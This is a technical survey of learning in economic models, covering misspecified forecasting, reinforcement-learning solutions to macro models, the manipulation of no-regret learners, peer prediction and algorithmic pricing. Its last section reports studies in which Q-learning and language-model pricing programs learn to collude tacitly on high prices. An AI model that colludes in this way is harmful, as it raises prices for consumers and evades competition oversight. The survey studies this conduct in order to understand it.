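All of these learners use a forecasting rule that can express the equilibrium forecast. Suppose instead that forecasters look only at wages, while the price equals half the expected price plus wage costs plus fuel costs, all measured as deviations from their averages. The two costs are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.4. Under rational expectations, a one-point rise in either cost raises the price by 2 points. Forecasters who regress the price on wages alone settle on a coefficient of 2.8, because it picks up part of the effect of fuel costs. The price then moves by 2.4 points for each point of wages and by 1 point for each point of fuel.

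These forecasters make errors they could avoid by looking at fuel costs. But the errors are uncorrelated with wages, so more data on wages and prices would not lead them to change the coefficient. Economists call this a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which each forecast is the best available within a limited class of rules, given the prices that those forecasts help produce. Learning is no slower than before, since b is still 0.5, but the fuel shock permanently has half the effect on the price that it would have under rational expectations.

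Berk-Nash equilibrium applies the same idea to games and to single decision-makers. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined it in 2016 and named it partly after the statistician Robert Berk, who proved in 1966 that a Bayesian whose list of models omits the true one settles on the model closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to the model that best fits the data, and the data depend on what the players do.

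Suppose a shop has no costs and sells 10 - p units at price p, apart from noise. It wrongly believes that each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by only half a unit, so it models sales as h - p/2 and estimates h from its own sales. Under this model, the best price is h. At a price of 6.67 the shop sells 3.33 units on average, which is what its model predicts with h at 6.67, so it sees no error in its records. The price that actually maximizes profit is 5, and the shop loses 11 percent of its possible profit. It would discover the mistake only by trying a very different price and estimating the slope as well as h.

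The shop's estimate of h responds to its own past value with a b of -0.5, so the shop reaches the wrong price quickly. A regression that settles fast and forecasts well is therefore weak evidence that the person using it is choosing well. Esponda and Pouzo show that if learners with wrong models settle down, they settle at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they may never settle. In 1991 Yaw Nyarko gave an example of a monopolist with a wrong model who switches between two prices forever.

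### Structural reinforcement learning

Restricted perceptions are also useful to the modeller, because they make the problem that Moll described, of households that must forecast the whole distribution of income and wealth, much smaller. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, a group that includes Moll, let households learn from simulated prices instead. They make three assumptions:

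- Households know their own preferences, budget and income risks. Only the behaviour of prices and of economy-wide shocks is unknown to them.
- Households see prices, past and present, but not the distribution of wealth. This alone gives up nothing, since under standard conditions an infinite history of prices is enough for rational forecasts.
- Households base their decisions only on their own situation, the current shock and current prices. This is the real restriction, and it makes the result a restricted perceptions equilibrium.

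The algorithm stores a household's policy as a table, which lists how much it consumes at each combination of wealth, income, shock and price. It then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate the economy many times (512 in the main experiments) with every household following the current table. A histogram tracks the distribution of wealth.
2. In each simulated period, find the price that clears the market. The table already contains what each household would save at every price, so adding up over the histogram gives total saving as a function of the price.
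3. Average the households' lifetime utility over the simulations.
4. Calculate how a small change to each entry in the table would change this average, while holding the simulated prices fixed, because no single household can move them. The households' own budgets and income risks are known, so this step needs no trial and error.
5. Move every entry a small step in the direction that raises utility, and stop when the largest change falls below a chosen tolerance.

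The second step saves a lot of time because older methods usually solve a separate equation for the price in every simulated period. Yang and colleagues solve the Krusell-Smith model, in which households save in productive capital, in 57 seconds on one graphics processor. A model in which households can only lend to one another takes 75 seconds, and a New Keynesian model with unequal households takes about 200. No team that entered an organised comparison of methods in 2010 could solve the lending model, and the organisers dropped it.

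Yang and colleagues compare their Krusell-Smith solution with a rational expectations solution in which a neural network takes the whole distribution as input. Given the same shocks, the two solutions produce nearly indistinguishable paths of total consumption and capital. This is not very surprising, because in that model the ratio of the wage to the rental rate of capital reveals the total stock of capital, and the two prices together reveal productivity. Households that see prices therefore know average wealth, which Krusell and Smith found to be almost all that a forecaster needs.

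The lending model is a better test because its single interest rate reveals less. Households' consumption barely changes when they can also use last period's interest rate. This is reassuring, but one extra lag is only a small part of the full history, and Yang and colleagues do not compare this version with a rational expectations solution.

The policies are least certain at wealth levels that simulated households rarely reach. With 512 simulations, ten training runs agree closely except at high wealth, and with 24 simulations, rich households' decisions vary a lot from run to run. A household in the Krusell-Smith model sees about 220,000 simulated histories before the algorithm stops, so the 57-second run time does not indicate how fast real people learn. Yang and colleagues say they are not modelling human learning. They say the method meets Moll's criteria of tractability and some immunity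 to the Lucas critique, but not his criterion of consistency with evidence on expectations.

### Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model

In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank of England, a household starts out knowing only its own preferences. Neural networks determine its actions and are updated using the resulting utility. The model has one household, flexible prices and two steady states. In one, inflation is at the central bank's target. In the other, known as a liquidity trap, inflation is low and the interest rate is close to zero.

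If the government raises taxes enough to keep its debt under control, least-squares learners can reach the target steady state but not the liquidity trap. The parameter b helps explain why. Lenders who expect an extra point of inflation require an interest rate about a point higher. If the central bank raises its rate by r points for each point of inflation, it will set that higher rate only if inflation is about 1/r points higher. Allowing for the discount factor delta, b is 1/(delta × r). At the target, with r at 1.5 and delta at 0.99, b is 0.67 and beliefs converge. In the liquidity trap, r is below 1, so b is above 1 and beliefs move away. If the government does not raise taxes enough, people can learn the liquidity trap but not the target.

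Chen and colleagues find that their household can learn both steady states, the inflation target and the liquidity trap, even under combinations of monetary and fiscal policy that rule out least-squares learning. They explain that the household is guided by its long-run utility across all possible states, whereas the stability test for least-squares learning uses a linear approximation near each steady state. When the central bank responds strongly to inflation, the household tends to end up at the target, even though the liquidity trap would give it higher utility.

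Learning is slow, however, and can be unstable. The household usually finds the rational expectations solution but may not stay there, because it cannot recognise the solution. Chen and colleagues therefore use a stopping rule to end training early. This weakens the comparison with least-squares learning. E-stability concerns whether beliefs return to an equilibrium after a disturbance, and a household that has to stop learning to remain at an equilibrium does not show that kind of stability.

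Deep reinforcement learning also has little advantage in small models. Rawat found that dynamic programming took 14 seconds on a growth model with one household, while two deep reinforcement learning methods took 33 and 579 seconds per training run and did slightly worse.

### What "convergence" means here

Yang and colleagues stop training when the table stops changing, and most of this literature does something similar. Rawat reviews the macroeconomic applications and concludes that "convergence" in them means that training stopped changing the policy, not that the policy provably reaches an equilibrium of the model. Rawat does not attribute this to carelessness, since the standard theorems about equilibria often do not apply to these models or yield no computable bound. But when a model has several equilibria, the starting point may determine which one training finds, and Rawat notes that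 the papers do not test how much the starting point matters.

An experiment in Rawat's survey shows how much the two meanings can differ. It uses a mean-field game, in which there are so many small players that they are treated mathematically as a continuum, and each faces only the distribution of the others. The Krusell-Smith model is a mean-field game with added shocks that hit everyone. In the experiment, players on a line are penalized for moving and for being far from the average position, while a shared shock that they cannot see shifts them all. They are trained with an algorithm that is related to that of Yang and colleagues and keeps a memory of past averages.

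After training, Rawat calculates how much one player could gain by switching to its best response while the others keep their policies. This gain is the epsilon of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. With learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, it is about 1,316, 60 and 797 respectively. Even at the best rate, 0.001, a player with a total payoff of about -1,187 could improve it by about 5 percent. A modeller who checked only whether the policy had stopped changing would miss this. Calculating the gain takes one extra optimisation, so papers that use these methods could routinely report it.

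Of the methods that Rawat reviews for macroeconomics, one has a proof of convergence. The proof applies to mean-field games that satisfy a monotonicity condition, including games in which players do not all move at once. It also shows that the error from treating a finite population of N players as a continuum falls like N^(-1/2). For an economy of 10,000 households that error is of order 0.01, so assuming infinitely many players is usually a modeller's smallest concern.

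### Bounds for a finite amount of data

Xu, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regularized Competitive Equilibria of Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models with Reinforcement* *Learning*, prove a bound on the distance from equilibrium after a given number of observations. Their households face income risks whose probabilities nobody knows in advance, and firms' decisions determine the wage and the rent on capital. There are no economy-wide shocks. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

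1. Given the households' current saving policy, compute the wage and rent that firms would set.
2. Take M observations of households at that wage and rent, and estimate from them the long-run value of each saving decision. The estimate must be concave, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Update the policy.

The target is a regularised equilibrium, in which households spread their choices around the best one, as in exponential weights, instead of always picking it. This gives each household a unique policy that doesn't jump when an estimate changes slightly.

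After T rounds, the error in the wage and rent has two main parts. One shrinks like kappa^T, where kappa bounds how strongly one round's market conditions affect the next. The other comes from limited data and shrinks like M^(-2/(d+2)), or M^(-4/(d+4)) with a better regression method, where M is the amount of data and d is the number of variables in a household's problem. With wealth, income and saving, d is 3, and cutting this part of the error tenfold takes about 320 times as much data at the first rate and 56 times as much at the second. With ten variables, it takes a million times as much at the first rate and about 3,200 times as much at the second. In 50 simulated trials on a standard model of this kind, the errors in the wage and rent fell at about the M^(-2/(d+2)) rate.

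The first part of the error shrinks much faster than the error in least-squares learning. If kappa is 0.9, it falls by a factor of ten in 22 rounds, while least-squares learners with b at 0.9 need ten billion periods. Although kappa and b are different parameters, the comparison shows that much of the slowness comes from averaging over prices that the learners' own outdated beliefs produced. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues instead discards the old data and collects a fresh sample under the new conditions.

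The price of this speed is a demanding set of assumptions. Kappa must be below 1, and it is

kappa = L (1 + J D²/zeta),

where L measures how strongly the wage and rent respond to households' behaviour, J is a constant, zeta is the strength of the regularisation, and D is the most by which any saving policy could over-represent a situation compared with the data. If some policy would make a certain level of wealth ten times as common as it is in the sample, D is at least 10 and its square at least 100. A modeller can offset this with a large zeta, but that moves the regularised equilibrium further from the one that economists usually want. The algorithm also needs its M observations at each trial wage and rent. A simulator can supply them, but a real economy never stands still at a wage that somebody wants to test.

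## Learners facing someone who plans ahead

A search engine that auctions advertising space sees every bid, and many of its bidders use standard software. It can therefore design today's auction partly to influence what the bidders will learn. Regret does not measure the harm this can do to a bidder, because it holds the other side's moves fixed.

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy to which the other player best responds. In a Cournot market with two firms and no costs, each firm produces 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium and earns 0.111. If one firm could commit to producing 1/2, its rival would do best to cut its output to 1/4, and the committed firm would earn 0.125. A computer can find the Stackelberg value quickly in any two-player game whose payoffs it knows (*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026)).

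A leader, meaning a player who faces a no-regret learner, can always earn about its Stackelberg payoff per round by repeating its Stackelberg strategy, because the learner comes to best-respond. If the learner is indifferent between two replies, the leader changes its strategy slightly so that the learner favours the reply the leader prefers (Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*). A learning rule is manipulable if, in some game, a leader can earn more than its Stackelberg payoff by an amount per round that does not vanish as the number of rounds grows.

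A leader may fail to earn even the Stackelberg value when it faces several learners or does not know their payoffs. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than this value. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the leader has to find the best commitment by playing. The number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based (it nearly always plays the action with the best past average), but only polynomially if the learner has vanishing swap regret.

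### Up for half the game, then Down

Hartline uses a small game from Deng and colleagues to show that mean-based rules are manipulable. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | -2, -1 | -2, 0 |
| Down | 0, -1 | -2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best reply to Down is Mid. To make Right a best reply, the leader must play Up at least half the time, and its average payoff is then at most 0. If it plays Up more than about 91 percent of the time, the learner prefers Left and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

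Suppose instead that the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest running total.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action | Leader's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | -1,000 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | -900 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,500 | -400 | -500 | 0 | Right | 800 |
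| 2,000 | -900 | 0 | 0 | Game ends | 1,800 |

The leader averages 0.9 per round, and this approaches 1 as the learner's payoff of 0.1 shrinks towards zero. Mid is the best reply to Down from round 1,001 onwards, but its total is negative after the first half and returns to 0 only as the game ends. The learner earns 0 overall, as it would have by always playing Mid or Right, so it has no regret.

Exponential weights shifts between actions more gradually, which reduces the leader's payoff. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the standard learning rate, the leader earns about 0.38 per round over 2,000 rounds and 0.83 over 200,000. The leader does better in longer games because the standard learning rate falls only as T^(-1/2), while the gaps between the running totals grow in proportion to T, so the learner more closely follows the action with the highest total.

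Deng and colleagues treat the leader's general problem as one of steering the learner. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running payoff totals, and each move by the leader changes those totals in a known way. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the leader's best sequence of moves.

### Why swap regret protects the learner

In the 900 rounds in which the learner played Right, Mid would have earned it 1 every time. Its swap regret is therefore 0.45 per round, although its regret is zero. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner whose swap regret vanishes cannot be pushed beyond the Stackelberg value. Hartline's version of the proof has four steps:

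1. Sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, note the leader's mix of actions in those rounds and how much the learner lost per round by not playing something better.
2. If the learner lost nothing, b is a best reply to that mix. The leader could have committed to the same mix in a single game, so its average payoff in these rounds is at most the Stackelberg value.
3. If the learner lost r per round, the leader may have earned more. Its highest possible payoff, given that b is within r of a best reply, is a concave function of r made up of straight segments. It therefore exceeds the Stackelberg value by at most C × r, where C depends only on the game.
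4. Average over the learner's actions. The leader's payoff is at most the Stackelberg value plus C times the learner's swap regret.

In the game above, C is 2, and the leader's 0.9 is exactly twice the learner's swap regret. Against a learner who uses Blum and Mansour's construction, which runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action, the leader can earn at most about 0.32 per round over 2,000 rounds and 0.03 over 200,000. This learner limits the leader's earnings because it starts a new tally when it switches to Right, and Mid immediately looks better in that tally.

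A learner with only two actions, A and B, needs no special construction, because replacing every A with B is the same as always playing B, so low regret implies low swap regret. With more actions, low swap regret is also necessary to keep a leader from beating its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any sequence on which a rule has high swap regret into a game in which a leader beats that value against the rule.

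The protection can take a very long time to arrive because C can be very large. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. It therefore prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up at all, and the Stackelberg value is 0. But C is 100 in this game. If the leader always plays Up, a learner who uses exponential weights is slow to switch to Right because the advantage is only 0.01. By my calculation for the standard learning rate, the leader earns about 0.40 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.08 over a million. The learner loses less than 0.01 per round, which matters little to it, but the delay matters to the modeller because the Stackelberg value is a poor prediction of what the leader earns.

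### A buyer with a private value

Private information gives a planner new ways to exploit a learner. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it varies by round. The value is 1/4 in 50% of rounds, 1/2 in 25% and 1 in 25%, so it averages 1/2. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round.

The buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price it learns only afterwards. The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. A mean-based buyer, who keeps a separate tally for each value, behaves as follows:

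- At a value of 1, it always bids 1.
- At a value of 1/2, it gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second. Its tally reaches zero only at the end, so it also bids 1 throughout.
- At a value of 1/4, it gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so it gives up two thirds of the way through the game.

The seller earns 1/3 per round. By adding more bids, each of which starts free and later becomes expensive, the seller can keep the buyer purchasing in every round while leaving it almost no surplus, whatever its value. The seller's revenue per round then approaches the buyer's average value, 1/2. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

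This scheme does not resemble a real auction, and it relies on buyers who bid more than their value. Buyers who never overbid lose less, but the seller can still gain from a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time. Suppose the buyer above may bid 1/4 or 1/2, and a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game. At a value of 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 throughout, because the lower bid's tally catches up only at the end. The seller earns 7/24 per round, or about 0.29.

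Having no swap regret, measured separately for each value, does not protect the buyer here. In the scheme with free items, the buyer with a value of 1/2 bids 1 in every round and breaks even, as it would have by bidding 0. Buyers with the other two values have no swap regret either. But the buyer with a value of 1/2 would have earned 1/6 per round by copying the buyer with a value of 1/4, who stopped earlier. Braverman and colleagues construct a rule that also has low regret towards what the buyer would have done at each lower value, and against this rule the seller can do no better than the best fixed price.

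Swap regret is hard to define when a player has private information or several moves in a row, because the player chooses among complete plans. Suppose a bidder bids high half the time at each of two values. The bidder may be alternating between "always high" and "always low", or between "high only at the first value" and "high only at the second". A rule that substitutes one plan for another can have very different effects in these two cases, although every average payoff is the same. Researchers have therefore proposed many definitions. The strongest ones protect the learner but seem to be intractable to minimise, and it is unclear what the easier ones guarantee.

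*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) defines profile swap regret, which has both properties. It uses only the average record of how often each of the learner's choices coincided with each of the leader's. For any division of this record into parts in which the two sides' choices are independent, we can add up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each part. Profile swap regret is the smallest such total over all possible divisions. If it is zero, the record could have come from a leader who made a few commitments and a learner who best-responded to each, so the leader cannot have beaten the Stackelberg value.

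A rule is non-manipulable in these games if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a rule that runs in reasonable time and limits the leader's total gain over T rounds to order sqrt(dT), or sqrt(d/T) per round, where d measures the size of the game. Calculating profile swap regret from a given history is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it, even though a learner can keep the regret low. The equivalence assumes that the learner sees the leader's actions. A learner who sees only the payoff each of its own choices would have given needs a stronger condition.

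Advertisers with limited budgets also cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence of opposing play. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) therefore considers low regret only against opponents whose behaviour is stable, and compares the leader's earnings with a version of the Stackelberg value that accounts for the budgets.

### Designing rules without a shared prior

Economists call the party that plans ahead the principal and the one who responds the agent. The principal may be an employer who writes a contract or a company that designs a clinical trial. The standard theory assumes that the principal and the agent hold the same prior about the unknown state of the world, such as whether a drug works.

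*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops this assumption. Its main example is a drug company that wants a regulator to approve as many drugs as possible, while the regulator wants to approve only good ones. With a shared prior that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial always gives a favourable result for a good drug and does so half the time for a bad one. A drug with a favourable result is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and approves two thirds of all drugs.

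Without a prior, new drugs arrive in an arbitrary order, and both sides learn each drug's quality after the decision. The company's benchmark is the best single trial in hindsight, including how the regulator would have responded to it. No company can guarantee matching this benchmark against every regulator, even if the regulator is assumed to have low regret. A regulator who secretly knew which drugs were good could make many deliberate mistakes and still have low regret. If it made them only when the company used a certain trial, the company would end up far below its benchmark.

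Camara and colleagues instead assume low counterfactual internal regret. If the regulator's behaviour under one sequence of trials shows that it can tell some drugs apart, it must make full use of that information under every other sequence too. Their mechanism then does the following in each round:

1. Make a calibrated forecast of the state, such as the chance that the drug is good.
2. Treat the forecast as the shared prior and choose the policy that does best if the agent's response may fall short of optimal by a small margin, epsilon. In the example, the company could recommend approval for 45 percent of bad drugs instead of 50, so that the regulator clearly prefers to approve.
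3. Ignore the agent's past responses when choosing policies, so that the agent has no reason to respond strategically.

The principal's average payoff approaches the benchmark if the agent knows no more than the principal does. If the agent may know more, part of the gap between the payoff and the benchmark remains.

The guaranteed speed is extremely slow. For an agent with no regret and no extra information, the gap is of order

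epsilon + (1/epsilon) × [n delta^(1-n) T^(-1/4) + delta^(1/2)],

up to logarithms, where n is the number of states and delta is the spacing of the grid of forecasts. With two states, the best choices of epsilon and delta make this fall like T^(-1/24), so halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many rounds. With ten states, the exponent is 1/152. The theorem shows that a principal can do without the shared prior in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for any real sequence of drugs.

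Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, remove the exponential dependence on the number of states. Full calibration requires forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which each possible forecast is made, and the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially with the number of states. Collina and colleagues need forecasts to be right on average only within groups of rounds in which the principal chooses the same policy and expects the same response. With ten policies and two responses, there are at most twenty such groups. The regret bound then grows only linearly with the number of states, and the running time is polynomial.

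They also simplify what the agent must do. It must have low swap regret within each group of rounds that share a policy and a recommended response, and within each group its actions must look almost independent of the state. An agent that follows the recommendations meets both conditions. Collina and colleagues show that some condition like the second is necessary. Without one, the principal can fail even when it only chooses what share of the revenue to pay the agent.

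Camara and colleagues also had to assume that whenever the agent is nearly indifferent between two responses, the principal is too. Collina and colleagues avoid this assumption in two important cases: contracts that pay a fixed share of revenue, and persuasion with two states, as in the drug example. In both cases, they choose policies that leave the agent with no near-ties that matter to the principal. They also give a game in which no such policy exists.

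### Paying for honest reports

Some designers want information that nobody can check, such as labels for photographs or grades for essays. Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with someone else's. In one popular scheme, Alice earns 1 if her report on a task matches Bob's, and loses 1 if it matches his report on the previous task. Suppose each sees a signal of 0 or 1 on every task, both signals are equally common, and the two agree 80 percent of the time. If both report honestly, Alice earns an average of 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3 per task. If she always reports 1, she matches Bob's reports on both tasks equally often and earns an average of 0.

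Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, but Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, show that no-regret learners may not reach it. For any scheme that bases payments on a fixed number of recent reports, some pair of no-regret rules leads to reports that ignore the signals. The players in effect collude on a sequence of reports that leaves neither with any regret.

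The scheme works for a narrower class of learners, whose choice probabilities are a fixed function of their accumulated rewards. The function must favour actions with higher totals, treat all actions alike, and give the leading action a probability that approaches one fast enough as its lead grows. Exponential weights with a constant learning rate qualifies. The total for always reporting 1 stays between -1 and 1, because the next round's loss cancels each round's gain. The total for honesty can grow without limit, and once both players have high totals for honesty, each player's honesty raises the other's total. With probability one, either both end up reporting honestly or both end up reporting the opposite of what they see. A designer who knows which signal is more common can correct the reversed reports.

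Feng and colleagues added the condition on how fast the function approaches certainty after Sergey Alexeev found an error in the original proof. They give no rate of convergence, and their simulations used signals that violate the theorem's assumptions, so it is unknown how long honesty takes to emerge. The learners who become honest here closely resemble the mean-based buyers whom a seller can exploit, and their predictability helps a designer whatever the designer's aims.

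### Lying to one's own software

A firm that uses a learning algorithm usually has to give it information first, such as the firm's costs. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether the firm should report this information truthfully. They study a Cournot market with two firms, each with a cost of 1/2 per unit, where the price is 1 minus total output and no-regret algorithms choose the outputs. Average play converges to the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

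| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (true) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

When a firm reports a cost of 3/8, its algorithm produces too much, and the rival's algorithm learns to produce less. The firm's output is then 1/4, the amount it would choose as a Stackelberg leader, so the false report acts as a commitment. The rival has the same incentive to misreport. When both firms report costs that are best replies to each other, they end up in the last row, where both earn less and consumers pay less than with honest reports.

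More generally, a player gains by misreporting if it has a dominant strategy (an action that is best whatever the other player does), its Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium, and it can misreport enough. Kolumbus and Nisan find that bidders prefer to give their software their true values in a first-price auction but to misreport them in a second-price auction, where a person bidding directly should be truthful.

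Low regret does not guarantee that the firm chose the right algorithm or gave it the right instructions, because a different choice would have changed the rival's play. This also applies to the learning rate. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), two firms choose the learning rates of their pricing software. Prices reach the competitive equilibrium whatever rates they choose, but the firms earn profits along the way, so each considers the whole path of prices when choosing its rate. A modeller who sets the learning rate eta to minimise regret therefore assumes that firms would not prefer another rate, but they may prefer one in a market with few competitors.

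## Pricing algorithms that learn to charge too much

Two firms that let learning software set their prices can end up charging far more than the competitive price, even if neither firm wants this and the programs never communicate. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of Q-learning, because the algorithm's convergence proof does not cover a rival that is also learning and so cannot predict the prices two such sellers will reach.

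### Two sellers that remember the last round

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set prices at the same time. Each firm's pricing program chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. It bases its choice on both prices from the previous round, so there are 225 possible states and its table has 3,375 entries, one for each combination of state and price. The program starts by picking prices at random, and in the main experiment the share of random prices falls to about 14 percent after 500,000 rounds.

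Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 percent (the competitive level) to 100 percent (the level of a perfect cartel). The average over 1,000 runs was 85 percent, and it stayed between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies. After prices had settled, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. In the next round, the rival cut its price and the first program kept its own low. Both then raised their prices gradually, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of runs. In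 about half of the runs, each program's strategy was an exact best reply to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect replies was 0.2 percent.

The programs never learned to punish forever, as sellers do in many textbook models of collusion. Calvano and colleagues explain that with so much random pricing, one program would soon have undercut the other by accident, and both would have been stuck at low prices. Punishment also requires a record of past prices and enough weight on future profit. When the programs had no access to past prices, the profit gain was small. When they had access but gave next round's profit a weight of only 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available price could account for about 12 percentage points of that.

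Game theorists have long known that high prices can be an equilibrium when firms compete repeatedly. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Recent work extends the theorem to players who learn. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers learners with bounded rationality, and *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) covers learners with memory.

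The second paper's proof suggests that such theorems imply little about speed. Each player departs from its current strategy in round t with a probability of at most gamma/t, and gamma must be small so that departures rarely overlap. With two players and a gamma of 0.1, the chance that both ever depart in the same round is at most about 3 percent. But each player then departs only about 1.4 times in the first million rounds, and ten departures would take about 10^43 rounds. The sellers in the simulations experimented far more often, so the theorem does not explain why they learned to collude.

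### How long it takes, and how to skip the wait

Calvano and colleagues treated a run as finished when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took between about 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on how much the programs explored. At a typical setting it took 850,000 rounds, or eight years for firms that change prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but this slow learning is the main reason to doubt that such programs would learn to collude in a real shop.

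Firms could train their pricing software in a simulator before using it. To test whether this would help, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had finished learning and paired them with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. It then recovered almost fully in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

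In 2026 experiments by Luo and co-authors, Q-learning, language models and a rule called UCB could all reach high prices much sooner than in earlier studies if they started from pre-trained policies. Hartline and colleagues cite these experiments in their July 2026 paper on equilibria that players cannot learn.

According to Hartline, a 2024 paper by Fish and co-authors showed that pricing programs built on language models also learn to sustain high prices through strategies that depend on past prices. This weakens the objection that learning takes too long, since language models can set prices without first being trained in a particular market. The outcome is also harder to predict, because a language model has no regret bound like the one for exponential weights. Inspecting the software may not help either. Hartline points out that the source code of a Q-learning program that colludes contains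 no sign of an intention to collude.

### High prices without memory or punishment

Sellers can also reach high prices even when they cannot punish each other. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulate two firms whose identical products cost 2 per unit. Customers buy one unit from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10, and the firms share the sale if their prices are equal. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, the two lowest available prices above cost. The firms' pricing programs have no memory of past prices and maximize only the current round's profit.

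Each program keeps one profit estimate per price, always charges the price with the highest estimate, and then moves estimates a tenth of the way towards the latest profit. The starting estimates lie between 10 and 20, above any profit the firm could make, so each program tries many prices before it settles. When the programs learned after each round what every price would have earned, they settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. When they learned only the profit they actually made, they took up to 4,600 rounds to settle, and the median price was 8.34. The lowest price in 100 runs was 5.06.

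In one run both firms settled at 8.89, so each earned half of 6.89, or about 3.45. A firm that charged 8.79 would have won every sale and earned 6.79. But the program had tried such prices earlier, when its rival often charged less and it sold nothing. Fifteen lost sales are enough to reduce the program's profit estimate for a price from 15 to 3.1. The program then stopped charging that price, so the estimate never recovered.

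It is a mistake to treat the profit from each price as a random draw from a fixed distribution, because that profit depends on what the rival has learned so far. Asker and colleagues prove that if programs maximize only current profit and have full feedback, any pair of prices they settle on is a Nash equilibrium. If the programs receive only their own profit as feedback, they have some chance of settling on any price on the list, depending on their starting estimates.

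Random experiments help less than one might expect. Asker and colleagues added 10,000 rounds of experimentation. In the most intensive version, the programs were still choosing 40 percent of their prices at random when those rounds ended, and the median price was still 4.15. Giving the programs one economic fact, that demand falls as the price rises, worked better. A program can then infer that after selling a unit at 5, it would have sold at least as much at 4. Programs using this rule settled on prices between 2.03 and 3.84, at least ten times faster.

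Programs that keep experimenting can go wrong in another way, which Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two sellers choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. The low price is always better for the individual seller, but Q-learners can keep returning to the high one:

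1. While both charge the high price, each program's estimate for it is close to 0.6.
2. Occasional tests of the low price earn 1. Eventually one program's estimate for the low price exceeds 0.6 and it switches.
3. The other program now sells nothing, so it soon switches too. Both earn 0.3, and their estimates for the low price fall.
4. Neither program has tried the high price much in the meantime, so its estimate is still high, and both return to it.

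The programs experiment independently, but their payoffs depend on each other's prices, so their errors become correlated. This produces a cycle in which they charge the high price most of the time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that Q-learners without memory collude more the more often they update their prices at the same time, which fits this explanation.

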